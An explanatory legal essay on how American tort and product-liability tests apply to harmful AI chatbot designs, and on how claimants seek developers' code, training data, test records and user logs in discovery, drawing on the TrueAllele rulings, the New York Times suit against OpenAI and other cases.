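# Judging whether an AI design was reasonable when the developer holds the evidence and the expertise

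## What does a court ask when it judges an AI design?

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets injured people recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Over the past century, American courts have used it to develop tests for whether a manufacturer designed a product, such as a car or a forklift, with enough regard for safety. Claimants, the people or public bodies that sue over alleged harm, now rely on the same tests in cases about artificial intelligence, especially chatbots. The defendant is usually the developer, the company that trained or designed the system. The tests suit AI fairly well, but applying them requires facts about how often a system fails and what a safer version would have cost. The developer holds most of those facts and employs many of the people who can interpret them.

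In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reviewed thirteen recent complaints against the company. Eight state attorneys general had filed suits on a single day that October, and private plaintiffs filed the other five complaints.

When a court judges an AI design, it is settling a dispute about harm that has already happened. It decides whether the defendant wronged the claimant and, if so, what the defendant owes. Regulators and incident boards may look at the same design for other reasons. A regulator sets rules for a whole industry and can act before anyone suffers harm, for instance by refusing to approve a product. An incident board investigates an accident to find its causes and recommend changes, and typically leaves blame and compensation to others. A board could therefore explain a chatbot's failure in full without deciding whether the developer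 was careless.

People disagree about how much of this work courts should do. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would leave most of it to them, arguing that regulators have to guess where a technology is heading, while general tort principles develop case by case. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies authorised by government certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Dickinson's position depends on courts being able to establish the facts in each case, which is difficult when the case involves AI.

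### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. In *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.* (1970), a case about an earthmoving machine with no rear-view mirrors, the Supreme Court of California described reasonable care in design as weighing the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of an effective precaution.

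Judge Learned Hand had already put that balance into algebra for a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left 21 hours before it broke away, and nobody was aboard to notice the damage. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

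$$B < PL$$

Hand applied the formula without numbers. He reasoned that the risk varies with place and time, and held that in a crowded wartime harbour it was fair to require an attendant aboard during working hours.

Suppose now that a chatbot, over a long conversation, encourages a distressed user to self-harm, and the user is injured. The claimant argues that the developer should have added a safeguard that recognises such conversations and steers the user towards help. A safeguard rarely removes a risk entirely, so the sensible comparison is between its cost and the *reduction* in expected harm. If *N* people use the chatbot, and each user's yearly risk is *p₀* without the safeguard and *p₁* with it, the developer should have installed it when

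$$B < (p_0 - p_1) \times N \times L$$

In an invented example, the safeguard costs $4 million a year, the chatbot has 100 million users, and the court values each serious harm at $5 million.

| | If the safeguard works well | If it barely works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in each user's yearly risk | from 3 to 1 in 10 million | by 1 in a billion |
| Serious harms prevented per year | 20 | 0.1 |
| Value of those harms | $100 million | $0.5 million |
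| Cost of the safeguard | $4 million | $4 million |
| Leaving it out was | negligent | not negligent |

The safeguard breaks even if it prevents 0.8 harms a year, a fall in risk of 8 in a billion per user. The two columns differ only in how well the safeguard works, and if that figure exists anywhere, it is in the developer's tests. An outsider has little hope of measuring it, because someone who followed 100,000 users for a year would expect to see only 0.03 serious harms, even at the higher risk of 3 in 10 million.

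Even the developer probably has only an estimate. Tests before release can show how often a model gives a bad reply to test prompts, but estimating injuries from those results requires further assumptions. The burden *B* can also be disputed. If the safeguard also interrupts harmless conversations, and each user loses a dollar's worth of usefulness a year, *B* rises from $4 million to $104 million. Omitting the safeguard is then no longer negligent, even in the left-hand column.

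Showing that no competitor ran a safeguard may not be enough to excuse a developer for omitting it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the barge case, Hand held for the Second Circuit that following common practice is not a complete defence. Two tugs had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The tugs' radio receivers, which belonged to the masters personally, were out of order, so the masters missed a forecast that would have sent them to shelter. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence usually matches common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

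Hand did not strictly need to go so far, because he also found that the trade had no settled custom about radios. Later courts have still cited the case repeatedly for the rule that industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the matter. Hand said that when some in a trade have thought a device necessary, a court may conclude that they were right and the others too slack. A claimant in an AI case who can show that one rival already runs the safeguard therefore has a useful argument that requires nothing from the defendant's files. The argument is harder to make than it was for radios, which were cheap and obviously useful to a tug, because a judge cannot tell by looking whether a conversation filter works.

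Developers can also contest negligence before a court does any balancing. In a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Defective design

Claimants can also sue under product liability, where the jury judges the product and not the company's conduct. In the leading California case, *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), Ray Barker was using a high-lift loader to lift lumber on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped clear, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. The Supreme Court of California explained that a manufacturer that took reasonable precautions may escape a negligence claim and still be liable if its design proves unsafe in hindsight.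 The court also separated manufacturing defects from design defects. If a bottle explodes because of a manufacturing flaw, comparing it with the maker's other bottles reveals the defect. A design defect is present in every copy, so there is no sound copy to compare with.

For a chatbot, the design would include the trained model, its standing instructions, any filters around it and the interface. Every user of a given version gets the same design, but the same prompt can produce different replies, so one terrible reply is weak evidence about the design. A jury would want to know how often the system produces such replies, and whether another design would have produced fewer.

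A claimant can take this route only if a chatbot counts as a product. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is one in the Florida litigation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If a judge agrees, the claimant has to rely on theories about the company's conduct, such as negligence.

**Consumer expectations.** Under the first of *Barker*'s two tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect it to be when they use it as the manufacturer intended or could reasonably have foreseen. This test helps claimants because they may need neither experts nor company records. A bus passenger who fell on a sharp turn got her case to a jury with her own testimony and photographs showing no grab bar within reach.

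California's courts have since narrowed the test. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), a wheel had torn loose in a collision and the car's floor had crushed the driver's ankles. The Supreme Court of California held that consumers could not know from ordinary experience how safely a car should perform in such a crash. In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), Mallory Harcourt had left the key fob in her new Tesla, which had no start button, and her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car in gear and drove it into her. She relied on consumer expectations alone, arguing that people expect that a toddler cannot start and drive a car. The trial judge said that she "may be right" that the car was defective but dismissed the case. The California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal because her case did not involve a product failure about which ordinary users share minimum safety assumptions.

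A claimant who says that people expect a chatbot never to encourage self-harm is making much the same argument as Harcourt. The argument may do better here, since *Soule* left room for extreme failures, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight, and a jury could see a single shocking reply that way. Harm that built up over weeks of conversation looks more like the facts of *Soule* itself. The product's familiarity also matters, and judges disagree about it. One California appeal court treated air bags as commonplace enough for the test, while another, in *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999), held that jurors needed expert testimony to weigh an air bag's risks and benefits.

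**Risk and utility.** *Barker*'s other test is the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit. A design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The court listed five factors that a jury may consider:

- the gravity of the danger
- the likelihood that it will occur
- the feasibility of a safer design
- the cost of that design
- the drawbacks of the safer design for the product and its users

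This is close to Hand's balance with the product in the place of the barge owner. In the invented example the factors correspond to the $5 million, the 3 in 10 million, the safeguard itself, its $4 million price and the dollar of lost usefulness. (In California the manufacturer has to win this argument once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury.)

Many courts expect the claimant to identify a **reasonable alternative design** that would have been safer. The American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" summarise American law and influence judges, adopted that approach in May 1997 and published it the following year. Its rule, quoted in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, is that a design is defective when a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided "the foreseeable risks of harm" and omitting it "renders the product not reasonably safe".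 Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the rule for the institute, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position in American case law and say that consumer expectations cannot work as a test on their own. Critics reply that the rule turns strict liability back into negligence.

Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, a claimant has to show that a safe and reasonably feasible alternative existed, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The manufacturer has a "state of the art" defence if no available alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. If such an alternative did exist, the jury still decides whether it was reasonable in the circumstances.

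The expert in *Barker* could point to outriggers, stabilising arms that many cranes and some loaders already had. It is also easy to name alternatives to a chatbot's design, such as a second model that screens replies, a limit on session length, or different training. But proving that one of them would have prevented the injury without spoiling the product requires running it with the defendant's model. The best evidence may be a variant that the developer tested and rejected. The choice of test also affects which records matter. Under the Restatement, the focus is on "foreseeable" risks, and so on what the developer knew or could have learned before release, whereas the hindsight allowed under *Barker* makes later evidence from real users relevant as well.

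All these routes require causation, and chatbots complicate it. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) points out that it is hard to establish that a chatbot's responses motivated a person's harmful behaviour, and that authorities can't easily test for this as they test ordinary products. With AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, a developer can also argue that the system's own choices came between the design and the harm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts look past those choices to the people who shaped the system, and treat its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This would give courts a starting point, but they would still need access to the architecture.

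### What developers hold and claimants lack

The *burden of proof* is the responsibility for producing evidence and persuading the judge or jury. In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. *Discovery* is the stage before an American trial when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, as long as the effort of producing it is proportionate to the case. *Expert evidence* is testimony from a specialist, and the judge decides whether it is sound enough for the jury to hear. In the invented example, a claimant who bears the burden and cannot learn how well the safeguard works will lose, even if the safeguard would have prevented 20 serious harms a year.

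*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) studies disputes over AI and similar automated systems and identifies seven things that developers have and claimants tend to lack. The right-hand column below applies each to the invented chatbot case.

| What the developer has | What it includes | What a claimant could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
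| Models | Internal weights, or the ability to send the model queries | Rerun the conversation with and without the safeguard |
| Data | Training data, human feedback, benchmark data | Check whether training rewarded the harmful behaviour |
| Documentation | Records of design decisions | Learn whether the developer considered the safeguard |
| Logs | Records of use after release | Estimate how often real users meet the failure |
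| Expertise | People who can build and test such systems | Frame precise requests and rebut technical claims |
| Compute | Large amounts of processing power | Run enough tests to catch a rare failure |
| Infrastructure | Tools for running and analysing models | Test without first having to build the tools |

Cen and colleagues argue that expertise, compute and infrastructure deserve as much attention as models and data, where public debate has concentrated. The example supports their argument, because a claimant who received the model but had no specialists or computers to run it would still not have the missing number.

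Many of these problems are old. As Cen and colleagues acknowledge, litigants have long fought over trade secrets, lost records and the cost of disclosure, often when the defendant understood the technology far better than the plaintiff. In 1978 the *Barker* court described the feasibility and cost of alternative designs as matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer".

Several of these problems are worse with AI. An engineer can inspect a loader years after the accident, but a developer may update or retire a model, and unless someone kept the version that caused the harm, nobody can examine it. Written descriptions are also less informative for AI systems than for machines, because nearly identical training procedures can produce systems that behave differently. Independent experts are increasingly scarce because skill and computing power are concentrated in the AI companies.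 And when an employer or insurer has bought the system from someone else, the developer may not be a party to the suit, which gives it stronger protection against demands for evidence.

The scarcity of evidence also makes more evidence harder to get. A claimant who demands evidence has to explain why it matters, which is often impossible without having seen some of it. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof" and propose a three-part test that judges could use to decide how much access to order. In the invented case, the claimant would have to persuade a judge that the safeguard tests are worth disclosing before knowing whether they show 20 prevented harms a year or 0.1.

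## Can claimants obtain the code, training data and test records?

American courts can order a company to hand over secret material, and often do so in commercial lawsuits. In disputes over AI and similar software, claimants have usually obtained only part of what they asked for, after long arguments and on terms the developer helped set. They have done best when they could point to something specific, such as a known fault in a rival program. An expert's general opinion that the material would be useful has rarely been enough.

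### From request to inspection

Suppose the claimant in the chatbot case asks for every test the developer ran on its self-harm safeguard. In a federal court, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. If the developer refuses, the claimant can ask the court to compel it. A magistrate judge, who handles much of the pretrial work, often rules first. The losing side can take its objections to the district judge in charge of the case, who will overturn the ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law.

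The developer may object that the tests are a trade secret, which is valuable information kept from competitors. The California Court of Appeal described how courts handle this objection in civil cases in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs* after the defendant. The developer first has to establish that the material is a trade secret. The claimant then has to show specifically that it is relevant and necessary to prove a material part of the claim, and that a fair result probably depends on it. If the claimant does so, the developer has to explain the disadvantages of a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.

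Protective orders can be strict. Under the California rules for criminal cases, a judge can limit access to a trade secret to the lawyers and approved experts, examine an expert's employment history, and reject an expert who competes with the owner unless nobody else is available. For the most sensitive material, the developer may keep the files and let the other side's expert inspect them on an isolated computer, sometimes with a company representative watching.

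Showing need is the hardest step for claimants, because they must justify a request for records that only the developer has seen. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22". In the cases they studied, some companies disputed the need by saying that published descriptions of the method were enough, or that their own studies had already proved the system reliable. Others said that a person had made the real decision, so the software was irrelevant.

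### Two rulings on TrueAllele

The most fully argued rulings on access to code come from criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples containing material from several people. It is made by Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company that Mark Perlin co-founded. The program produces a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the same data if an unrelated person did instead. No laboratory can measure the true value of such a ratio, so nobody can check an individual result against it.

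In 2012 prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with murdering a 17-year-old in Long Beach, California, in 1977. One laboratory had matched him to DNA from the victim and estimated that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would share the profile. Cybergenetics then analysed the evidence with its TrueAllele software and reported that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer pointed to the gap between the two figures and asked for TrueAllele's source code. The trial judge ordered Mark Perlin of Cybergenetics to produce it and, when the prosecution still refused to hand it over, barred the TrueAllele results from the trial.

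The Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order. The defence expert, Allan Jamieson, had declared that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but he had not said how he would use the code or what it might reveal. The defence also had TrueAllele's manuals, patent documents and published articles, and Cybergenetics was willing to explain the program to opposing experts. The judges accepted that the code might be useful but held that usefulness alone did not justify disclosure.

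Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016. Slides from Cybergenetics (2022) list the likelihood ratios that nine programs and methods produced from the Chubbs data, ranging from 10,000 to TrueAllele's 1.62 quintillion. The spread shows how heavily the result depends on choices inside the software, though it does not prove that TrueAllele was wrong, since a program that uses more of the data can justifiably produce a stronger result. Jamieson's declaration might have been more persuasive if it had shown that dependence with numbers.

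Six years after *Chubbs*, New Jersey's Appellate Division reached the opposite result in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors wanted to use TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. The trial judge first had to decide whether scientists in the field generally accepted the method, and the defence asked for the code before cross-examining Perlin.

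The prosecution offered to let an expert read the code under supervision and take notes by hand, but not copy anything. Mishandling the material, even through negligence, would trigger an automatic liability of $1 million, and the defence would have to carry $3 million of insurance. Perlin had estimated that a person reading the program's 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years. The appellate judges thought his estimate undermined the offer. They also noted that the model protective order of the federal court for Northern California, which hears some of the country's most valuable patent cases, allows experts to print portions of code and sets no financial penalty.

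The judges told trial courts to weigh four things: whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how well a protective order could guard the secret; and anything else particular to the case. Pickett's expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, had filed a 24-page declaration explaining what he would look for and why he needed to run TrueAllele's code as well as read it. He had already reviewed the code of two similar programs. The court ordered production under a protective order.

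The New Jersey court also examined the studies that were supposed to make a code review unnecessary. Cybergenetics, crime laboratories or both had conducted 36 validation studies of TrueAllele, and peer-reviewed journals had published seven. Perlin wrote or co-wrote six of the seven and gave professional guidance on the other. None of the 36 studies checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Eighteen courts had nevertheless refused independent review. Many of them relied on an early Pennsylvania decision that had itself relied on Perlin's work, and the New Jersey judges called this a "house of cards".

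The strongest evidence for Pickett came from another program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), developed by New York City's medical examiner. Prosecutors had used its results in thousands of cases. After a federal judge made the code available, outside reviewers found that FST dropped certain DNA locations from its calculation without any notice to the user, a step that no publication about the program described. According to the New Jersey court, FST overstated the likelihood of guilt as a result, and validation studies had not revealed the problem. The medical examiner phased the program out.

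Testing can also find such faults. The court conceded that testing had first exposed the errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. STRmix's makers (2021) complained that some outside briefs in the case had described their program incorrectly. Cybergenetics reported in *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) that the prosecutors asked the court to reconsider because they believed it had relied on incorrect information. The FST findings are enough to support the ruling without STRmix.

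*Pickett* remains unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which someone contested access to TrueAllele's code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. The legal standard for scientific evidence made little difference. The three successful requests were among the more recent, and in each case the defence could describe faults that independent reviewers had found in comparable software. Requesters can therefore avoid the circular demand by using evidence from another case. But the FST code was available only because an earlier judge had ordered its release, so someone must first win access without such evidence.

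These rulings apply only partly to AI. Pickett's liberty was at stake, and his lawyers could invoke the constitutional right to a fair trial, which an injured chatbot user suing for money cannot do. Source code is also less revealing for a language model, whose behaviour depends mostly on its training data and the numerical weights that training produces. Access to code may not be enough even for a simpler statistical system. When Houston teachers challenged software that scored their performance, their expert saw part of the code under a protective order but could not reproduce the scores, because each teacher's score depended on data about all the others. The court's objection to developers validating their own products applies more readily to AI, since most evidence about a chatbot's safety also comes from the company that sells it.

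### The New York Times and OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they copied its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other newspapers and authors have related claims. Because this is a copyright dispute, the court will not decide whether ChatGPT was safely designed. But the plaintiffs have spent three years trying to search OpenAI's training data and user logs, which a claimant in a design case would also want.

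OpenAI would not disclose the composition of its training data, citing commercial reasons, and at first did not search the data on the newspapers' behalf. It gave them access to two virtual machines (simulated computers) in what its lawyers called "a very, very tightly controlled environment". The newspapers had to write their own programs to search a vast dataset that OpenAI already knew well. They had spent more than 150 hours on this work when, on 14 November 2024, the programs and search results on one of the machines disappeared. The newspapers said OpenAI's engineers had erased them, while OpenAI blamed how the newspapers had used the machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to trace where their articles had gone.

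The newspapers then argued that OpenAI was better placed to do the searching. They served requests for admission, which are statements that the other side must admit or deny, and OpenAI protested that these amounted to nearly 500 million requests. The two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI would search for the newspapers' web addresses, such as those at nytimes.com, and for six-word sequences from their articles.

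The invented sentence "The mayor resigned on Tuesday after a damning audit" contains four overlapping six-word sequences, and a computer can search the training data for each of them. If another website reprinted the sentence with "Monday" in place of "Tuesday", none of the four would match, because each contains "Tuesday". The address search would also miss the copy, because it is on a different site. Stock phrases cause false matches, since a six-word sequence such as "said in a statement on Monday" could come from any newspaper.

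This is a workable compromise for copyright, where the claimant already has the text to search for. It would help the claimant in the chatbot case much less, because training examples that taught a model to agree with a distressed user would have no fixed wording or particular web address. Finding them would require someone who could recognise them by meaning.

### The fight over user logs

The plaintiffs fared better with ChatGPT's logs of users' conversations, which can show whether and how often the model reproduces articles in practice. In November 2024 the newspapers learned that OpenAI had not been preserving all of these logs since the suit began. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly proposed an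 "AI privilege" for conversations with chatbots. The parties later agreed that the general duty to preserve new logs would end in late September 2025, but OpenAI kept the logs it had already saved.

The parties next argued over which logs OpenAI should hand over. According to the National Law Review (2026), OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations, but then wanted to produce only those involving the plaintiffs' works. Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) that she thought OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk given the protective order. In December she refused to reconsider. On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders and again rejected OpenAI's plan to search the logs and hand over only the matches, as the ABA Journal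 reported in *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

Judge Wang relied on three safeguards, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The sample was a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of existing logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order already covered the case. She also accepted that conversations without any of the plaintiffs' text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

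For design claims, the decision to require the whole sample may matter more than its size. An expert can estimate how common failures are from a full sample, but not from a set of hand-picked failures, which leaves out the conversations in which nothing went wrong. A type of harmful reply that occurred once in a million conversations would turn up about 20 times in 20 million. An expert could also use anonymised logs to count how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm, but not to find out whether anybody was hurt afterwards.

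In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, described as "recently discovered". Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) that the conversations predated a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, and that the same order covered parts of the journal kept by OpenAI's president. The claimant in the chatbot case would want the equivalent records. An expert could estimate how well a safeguard worked by comparing conversations from before and after the developer installed it, provided that not too much else had changed.

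The plaintiffs now say that much of their earlier effort was unnecessary. In July 2026 they accused OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They made the allegation in a request for penalties that also concerns deleted logs.

Disclosure has also produced evidence that searching the data could not have found. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, wrote in newly unsealed messages that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". His messages bear directly on whether ChatGPT harms the market for news. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers asserting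 rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling on fair use at the start of November 2026.

### Records that arrive late or never existed

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a court ruled before some of the most important records had surfaced. Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta withheld the mix of data behind Llama 2, citing competitive reasons. The court ordered Meta to produce the data it had used to train the model's behaviour on intellectual property, but rejected the request for the raw material behind such datasets as disproportionate. It relied on a passage in Meta's technical paper that called the raw data "massive compared to the datasets actually used". As Cen and colleagues point out, Meta had written the passage to explain why it preferred a small set of good examples to a large set of poor ones, but the court treated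 it as evidence of how burdensome disclosure would be.

Meta's witness testified that the company could not find details of what it had downloaded from one pirate library. Logs of those downloads appeared in April 2025. The writers suing Meta learned of an internal database recording its approvals of data sources only because another document linked to it. In June 2025 the judge ruled that Meta's training was fair use on the record before him, and said that plaintiffs with better evidence of market harm would often win. The court granted further discovery that November.

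Claimants may be unable to obtain test records if a company chose not to create them or had its lawyers supervise the testing. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, alleging that it discriminated by race, age and disability. The plaintiffs asked for the data Workday had used to check one tool for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The plaintiffs pointed out that the company's own fact sheet described statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer. Workday also claimed legal privilege, which protects confidential work with lawyers, over audits its in-house lawyers had directed, and the court asked for further argument on that point.

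In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, by contrast, people with developmental disabilities in Idaho obtained nearly everything they wanted about a tool that set their care budgets, including its training data and the weight it gave each factor. When they asked for records of accuracy and bias tests, they learned that the state had never run any. In a negligence case, proof that a developer skipped an obvious test could help the claimant considerably, but the claimant would still lack a figure for how well a safeguard works.

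### The developers' case

Companies have serious reasons to resist these requests. Perlin said that Cybergenetics had invested millions of dollars over 20 years in TrueAllele, sold licences from $60,000, and faced at least ten groups with similar software. A competitor that obtained the code could copy the product. The developer of a leading AI model could lose more, because anyone who obtains the model's weights has most of what the developer paid to create.

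Protective orders work reasonably well at keeping a developer's secrets from competitors, since a judge can exclude competitors and punish breaches. They protect less well against theft, because an expert's computer gives intruders another target and a court cannot recall a leaked file. Test records can also be dangerous if they leak, because a list of prompts that defeat a safeguard shows others how to defeat it. These risks are good reasons to keep weights and attack prompts on the developer's premises, but weaker reasons to withhold overall test results, such as the share of dangerous conversations that a filter caught.

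The privacy interest belongs to users, who did not choose to take part in the lawsuit and may have told a chatbot things they would tell nobody else. Removing names does not always protect them, since people describe their own lives in ways that others could recognise. But OpenAI is not a neutral guardian of their privacy because, as Cen and colleagues note, it has itself used people's conversations as training data.

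Judges find cost objections the hardest to check. The proportionality rule exists partly to stop claimants from using huge requests to force a settlement, but the company also influences how much production costs. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a suit over a Michigan system that wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud, the state agency estimated that a legal review of contractors' emails alone would cost $1.5 million. It also proposed to produce its records by opening them screen by screen, printing each page and scanning the printouts. Opposing lawyers said that a single database query could export the same information. The court rejected the cost objections and ordered production.

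### A test for deciding access

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test that would bring these arguments into one framework. They argue that it would need no new law because judges already weigh relevance, necessity and proportionality.

1. **Asymmetry.** The judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer holds.
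2. **Justified access.** The judge compares the request with a baseline, the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if it offers at least as much benefit to the claimant for each unit of risk to the developer:

$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}} \geq \frac{\text{benefit of baseline access}}{\text{risk of baseline access}}$$

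3. **Alternatives.** The developer can offer something else, such as a supervised inspection or a search that it runs itself. The substitute must be equally useful for what the claimant is trying to prove, and must not lower the ratio that the judge accepted.

In the chatbot case, the claimant has one transcript and the developer has nearly everything else, so the request passes the comparison of what each side holds. A sensible baseline would be supervised use of the version that caused the harm, both with and without the safeguard. The scores below are invented.

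| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline: supervised use of the model | 40 | 10 | 4 | |
| Records of the safeguard tests | 90 | 15 | 6 | passes |
| A million anonymised conversations | 60 | 20 | 3 | fails |
| A copy of the model's weights | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | fails |

The developer could then offer to show the test records in a secure room. If the expert could use them just as well there, and the risk fell from 15 to 10, the ratio would rise to 9. The judge should then accept the offer. A written summary by the developer's staff would not be enough, because the expert could not check it.

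The baseline is the best idea in the proposal. A claimant who has a recognised claim and survives the initial comparison can always ask for baseline access, which passes by definition, without first proving that it will reveal anything. The alternatives stage is also useful, because a developer that objects to one form of access has to suggest another that works equally well.

The scores are much harder to defend. Nobody can say how useful a test record will be before reading it, so asking for a score repeats the circular demand. Small disagreements can also change the outcome. If the judge put the risk of the conversations at 15 instead of 20, their ratio would be 4 and the request would pass.

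Cen and colleagues suggest measuring benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to achieve equivalent access. That is easier to estimate, but it favours requests for whatever was expensive to make. Suppose that reproducing the model would cost $500 million, and that disclosing the weights carries a 1 per cent chance of a $2 billion loss, or an expected loss of $20 million. The ratio of benefit to expected loss is 25. If supervised use is worth $200,000 and carries an expected loss of $50,000, the baseline is still 4, so the request for the weights passes easily, even though Cen and colleagues expect requests for full weights to fail.

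A ratio also does not reflect the size of the risk. If both scores for the test records were a thousand times higher, the ratio would still be 6, even if a loss on that scale would bankrupt the developer. A low baseline risk also makes the test harder to pass. Because anyone can already use a public chatbot, a judge might set the baseline risk at 1 instead of 10. The baseline ratio would then be 40, and even the test records would fail. Claimants could also get a failing request through by combining it with a stronger one. The conversations fail alone, but together with the test records they have a benefit of 150 and a risk of 35, so they pass with a ratio of about 4.3. A judge could avoid some of these results by scoring each item separately and capping the total risk.

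The opening comparison is also flawed. Read literally, it means the claimant's request fails if the developer's records would not prove the claim. But the claimant needs the records to find out whether they would. The sensible reading is that access should be able to settle the question either way.

Courts can reduce the guesswork by ordering a sample of the evidence first. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case from the early 2000s, restoring old emails from backup tapes would have been expensive, so the judge had a sample restored to see what it contained. She then ordered the wider search and made the claimant pay part of the cost. A judge in the chatbot case could likewise order the developer to produce the results of a few safeguard tests before deciding whether to order the rest.

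Choosing a useful sample and deciding whether a substitute is as good as the original still take technical knowledge. A judge would have to know, for instance, that tests of a later version may provide little evidence about the version that caused the harm. When the agency and its opponents disagreed about whether the database could export its own records, the Michigan judge declined to settle the point without hearing from technical staff on both sides.

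## What happens when the evidence is missing or withheld?

A court can decide a case without the key records as long as the law settles who loses if nobody can prove the point. American and European law offer four ways to do this. The mildest is to penalise a party that loses or withholds evidence. A somewhat stronger one lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. California goes further for product designs and makes the manufacturer prove that the design was sound. Under a European Union law that takes effect on 9 December 2026, judges will have to presume a defect in certain situations. Each could help the claimant in the chatbot case, who does not know how well the safeguard works.

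### Penalties for lost and withheld records

American federal courts deal with lost electronic records under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form in 2015. The rule applies only if a party should have kept the information because it faced or expected a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it from another source.

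The penalty then depends on the party's state of mind. If the loss has hurt the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the lawyers tell the jury what happened. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information before telling jurors to presume that the lost material was unfavourable to that party (an *adverse inference*) or ending the case in the opponent's favour. Some courts had allowed an adverse inference for negligence, but the drafters of the 2015 rule rejected this because carelessly lost information may have favoured the party that lost it.

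An adverse inference can strongly influence a jury. In the employment case *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, the judge found in 2004 that UBS staff had deleted relevant emails despite instructions to keep them. She allowed the jury to infer that the emails would have hurt the bank's case, and the jury awarded Laura Zubulake about $29 million.

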